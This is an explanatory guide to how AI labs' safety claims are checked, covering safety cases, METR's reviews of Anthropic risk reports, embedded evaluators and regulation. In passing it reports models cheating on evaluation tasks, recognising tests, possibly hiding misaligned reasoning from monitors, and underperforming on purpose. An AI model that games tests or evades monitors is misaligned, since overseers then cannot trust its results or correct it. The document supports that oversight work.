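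These rules would meet several criticisms that Barrett and colleagues made of Google's case. They start before the model is finished, they specify who accepts the risk, and they make a new problem a reason to reopen the argument. The dissent is a less demanding version of the outside review, though a company employee writes it. OpenAI calls the guidelines early, and Bu reports that the company is still putting them into practice.

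A written dissent is useful only if its author feels free to be blunt. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, says that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and it doesn't show that anyone has softened a dissent. But an outsider who reads that a safety case survived internal challenge should want to know who wrote the challenge and what it contained.

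### Objections to safety cases

Safety engineers object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. Firing a bird at an engine is one step among many. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. A proper case would begin before training and continue until the lab retires the system, and it could include decisions such as changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons.

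If labs leave all this out, they lose their best reason for using safety cases, which is that the method has worked in other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn of "paper safety", where a company fills in a document to confirm a decision it has already made. They see a similar worry in alignment researcher Greenblatt's work, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a safety case done properly is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

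This criticism fits Google's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro well, because that case rested on tests of a finished model and an analogy about oversight. It fits OpenAI's training guidelines less well. But labs may not be able to follow aviation fully, because an engineer can explain what each part of an engine does, and nobody can yet do this for a large model. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This difficulty is also a reason to accept less risk elsewhere, since a weaker argument leaves more room for error.

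Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. On this view, safety cases will depend on unprincipled judgement while companies remain under heavy pressure to keep going. Westover thinks the likely result is "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

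Westover argues against a specific policy that would require a company to halt development whenever outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Some of the objections apply mainly to that policy, such as the point that thieves could steal a company's methods even if it never released a dangerous model. Westover also thinks the policy would discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave, such as cyber evaluations. Google's rule could have a similar effect, because a worrying test result obliges the company to write a safety case.

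The point about dangerous models is the most serious, and Argon illustrates it. When a model clearly lacks an ability, a lab can make a simple argument that it is safe. Argon did too well on the stealth and situational awareness challenges for Google to reuse the argument that Phuong and colleagues made for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any replacement would have to rest on the model's behaviour or Google's monitoring, for which the evidence is much weaker. Safety cases may therefore be least convincing for the most dangerous models, where people need them most. Still, an auditor can examine and reject a weak argument if it is set out in full, but has no argument to examine if the lab only states that the model passed its tests.

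Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader complaint about the frameworks that these cases belong to. They wrote their essay for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose contributors speak only for themselves. They reviewed five companies' policies as of early 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or gave a process for estimating it. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee but made little allowance for any they had missed. Collman and colleagues think this implies far more confidence than the companies can justify.

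Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all rewritten their policies since then, so some of the details are out of date. The three authors also believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with the present level of understanding, which many people in the field dispute. Their complaint about missing numbers doesn't depend on that belief. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

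Labs could answer that nobody can reliably estimate such risks for AI, and that a made-up figure would give false comfort. Collman and colleagues would still want the figure, so that others could criticise it and the lab could improve it. A range would meet part of the labs' concern. If Google gave even a rough range for each sub-claim about cyberattacks, readers could see whether it was more worried about new kinds of attack or about abilities its tests had missed. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a lab should at least state which parts of its own case it considers weakest, which requires no numbers.

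## Find out who else has checked the claim

A lab that publishes an account of its tests is reporting on a model it wants to release. Outsiders can check a testing claim by running tests on the model, reviewing the lab's reasoning, or auditing whether the lab did what it said. Labs may call any of these "independent evaluation", but each confirms something different.

| Outside check | What it can confirm | Access it needs |
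|---|---|---|
| Tests on the model | The model still gets a safe result when someone else designs the test | The version the lab will release, a copy that doesn't refuse, its full written reasoning and the best available tools |
| A review of the reasoning | The lab's evidence supports its conclusion | The full report, the data behind it, and staff who will answer questions |
| An audit of conduct | The lab tested on schedule, kept its safeguards on and followed its own framework | Internal records, systems and staff, for as long as the claim lasts |

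An outside tester can reproduce a low score without showing that the score matters. A reviewer may judge an argument sound while relying on figures that nobody outside the lab has verified.

### Outside tests

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release to see how much AI research it could do. The testers used the model through a programming interface (API), and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and let them interview a researcher. METR found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could edit METR's summary before METR approved it. The tests used an early snapshot of the model, as the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro had.

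A tester who has only an API can't tell whether the lab has a tool that would elicit much better performance from the model. METR has therefore asked labs to fill in a checklist. The questions include whether the lab trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, whether it ever saw the model underperform on purpose, and whether METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. These questions cover much of what a testing claim assumes about elicitation, but the lab supplies the answers.

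### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means autonomous action by a misaligned model that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The team saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its finding that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy.

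METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out about ten weeks later and agreed that the risk was very low. METR also tried to verify Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed to interview only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which labs have used to decide when to test again.

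The review led to one important correction. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure may teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's list of significant issues fell from six in an earlier draft of the review to three in the final one.

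METR still thought that Opus 4 could pursue misaligned aims, or recognise a test, without writing anything down, but considered this unlikely to matter much in a model with such limited abilities. METR asked Anthropic to document incidents more thoroughly, test its monitors on models with known faults, and develop tests hard enough to put an upper limit on what later models could do.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and took about three weeks. METR again saw the unredacted report and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections to the evidence.

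One concerned the alignment tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, and METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain".

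The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. A reader who sees that a lab has "determined" that a model lacks an ability should therefore check whether the lab tested for it.

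METR asked Anthropic to replace the survey with more rigorous tests, investigate how often the model recognised that it was being evaluated, and keep some alignment tests completely separate from those it uses to improve its models. It also recommended increasing monitoring coverage of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. After Anthropic revised its report, METR updated its review, removing two significant issues and six minor ones.

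METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a reviewer, but no lab has it on the day of release. METR's agreement in March therefore doesn't show that the evidence from testing was enough in February.

In May, METR (2026) made this distinction more sharply in a review of another Anthropic report, on the risk of a catastrophe from models that automate research. METR said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative.

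### A disputed threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led to a disagreement about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed that threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic's overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said publicly in August that the speedup was not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR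 calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The estimate is so close to the threshold that "not yet crossed" and "plausibly crossed" are both defensible. But the public version understated the uncertainty, and METR could correct this only because it had read the private version. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks the models have already crossed the threshold.

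Readers outside Anthropic still can't examine most of the evidence. METR studied it for a longer investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

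Not every METR review is this thorough. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto it, as it could the March review, but made no redactions. METR usually describes its access and the lab's editing rights at the top of a review, and these details are worth reading before the conclusions.

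### Evaluators inside the lab

Someone has to watch a lab at work to find out whether it ignored a warning during training, because neither a test nor a review of a finished report would reliably show this. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with about the same access as an employee.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, observe release decisions and speak directly to staff. They can then verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. An embedded evaluator at Google could find out how often the company runs its regular tests.

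Six METR employees began work at Anthropic in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, a clear improvement on the terms of the March review. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

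On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Google has taken part in a more limited exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR called the assessment a pilot, and it covered a single month.

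Apollo Research proposed in September that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the claims a lab makes. Responding to this general idea in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as possible.

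Both approaches seem useful for a testing claim, because different parts of the claim need different checks. An evaluator can check whether a lab tested a named version on a given date. But it takes research to find out whether the test would have caught a dangerous model, and a lab's records may not contain the answer.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader needs some way to tell a brief outside check from a thorough one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which run from time-limited audits to continuous verification:

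- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
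- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking less for granted and examining more of the company's systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so even the most thorough audit available today can't rule out that a lab has deceived its auditors in some important way. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears to offer the kind of access that AAL-2 requires, but access is only one part of an audit.

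Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically once any of those conditions fails. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, a new release or serious incident would trigger a further review, and automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest. Under these rules, Google would have needed a further review in July before relying on February's results for a new model.

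The proposal may be biased because some of its authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates to do the auditing. It does call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Doubts about the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Companies in other industries also pay their auditors, but an auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't choose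 an auditor for its leniency, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between labs and auditors.

An evaluator can have social as well as financial ties to the companies it checks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have a conflict of interest.

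METR's record partly answers the concern that it may be anxious to please Anthropic. It has published findings that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, which an evaluator with that motive would probably have avoided. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. An embedded evaluator can't stop a release, though it can make a broken promise public.

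Making evaluators more independent wouldn't solve the scientific problem. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An independent evaluator who reruns the lab's tests would miss whatever those tests miss. Publishing the evidence also helps here, because other scientists can then judge the evaluator's work.

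### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

An outsider needs no access to check what a lab has promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

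Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the top scorer on every criterion would have reached 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

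Testing claims depend most on risk analysis and evaluation, which had the lowest combined score. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Governance had the widest gap between the median and the best practice. Companies can copy governance from older industries fairly easily, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that don't exist yet. The low scores therefore partly reflect the choice of standard. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to learn from accidents, so a score of 34% against their practices doesn't mean that Anthropic does only a third of what is currently possible. The 54%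 figure is a fairer target because at least one company had already made each commitment behind it.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The scoring also involved subjective judgement. Some scores are out of date, since Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and has amended it since, and Google issued version 3.1 of its own in April. The newer versions may not score higher, because Stelling and colleagues had already found that some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification.

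### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing the EU's code of practice.

The code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests throughout the model's life at trigger points the company chooses, such as dates, amounts of training computation or stages of development. The company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, which is a firmer timetable than Google has given the public. There are exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

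California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their danger thresholds. The framework must also cover models used only internally. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

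Neither set of rules requires a company to prove that its model is safe. The EU code comes closer because a company must justify its view that the risk is acceptable, but the company sets the criteria itself. California's SB 53 requires a company to make disclosures and follow its own framework, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. A company that follows a weak framework and truthfully reports a clean result from a poor test could fully comply with SB 53.
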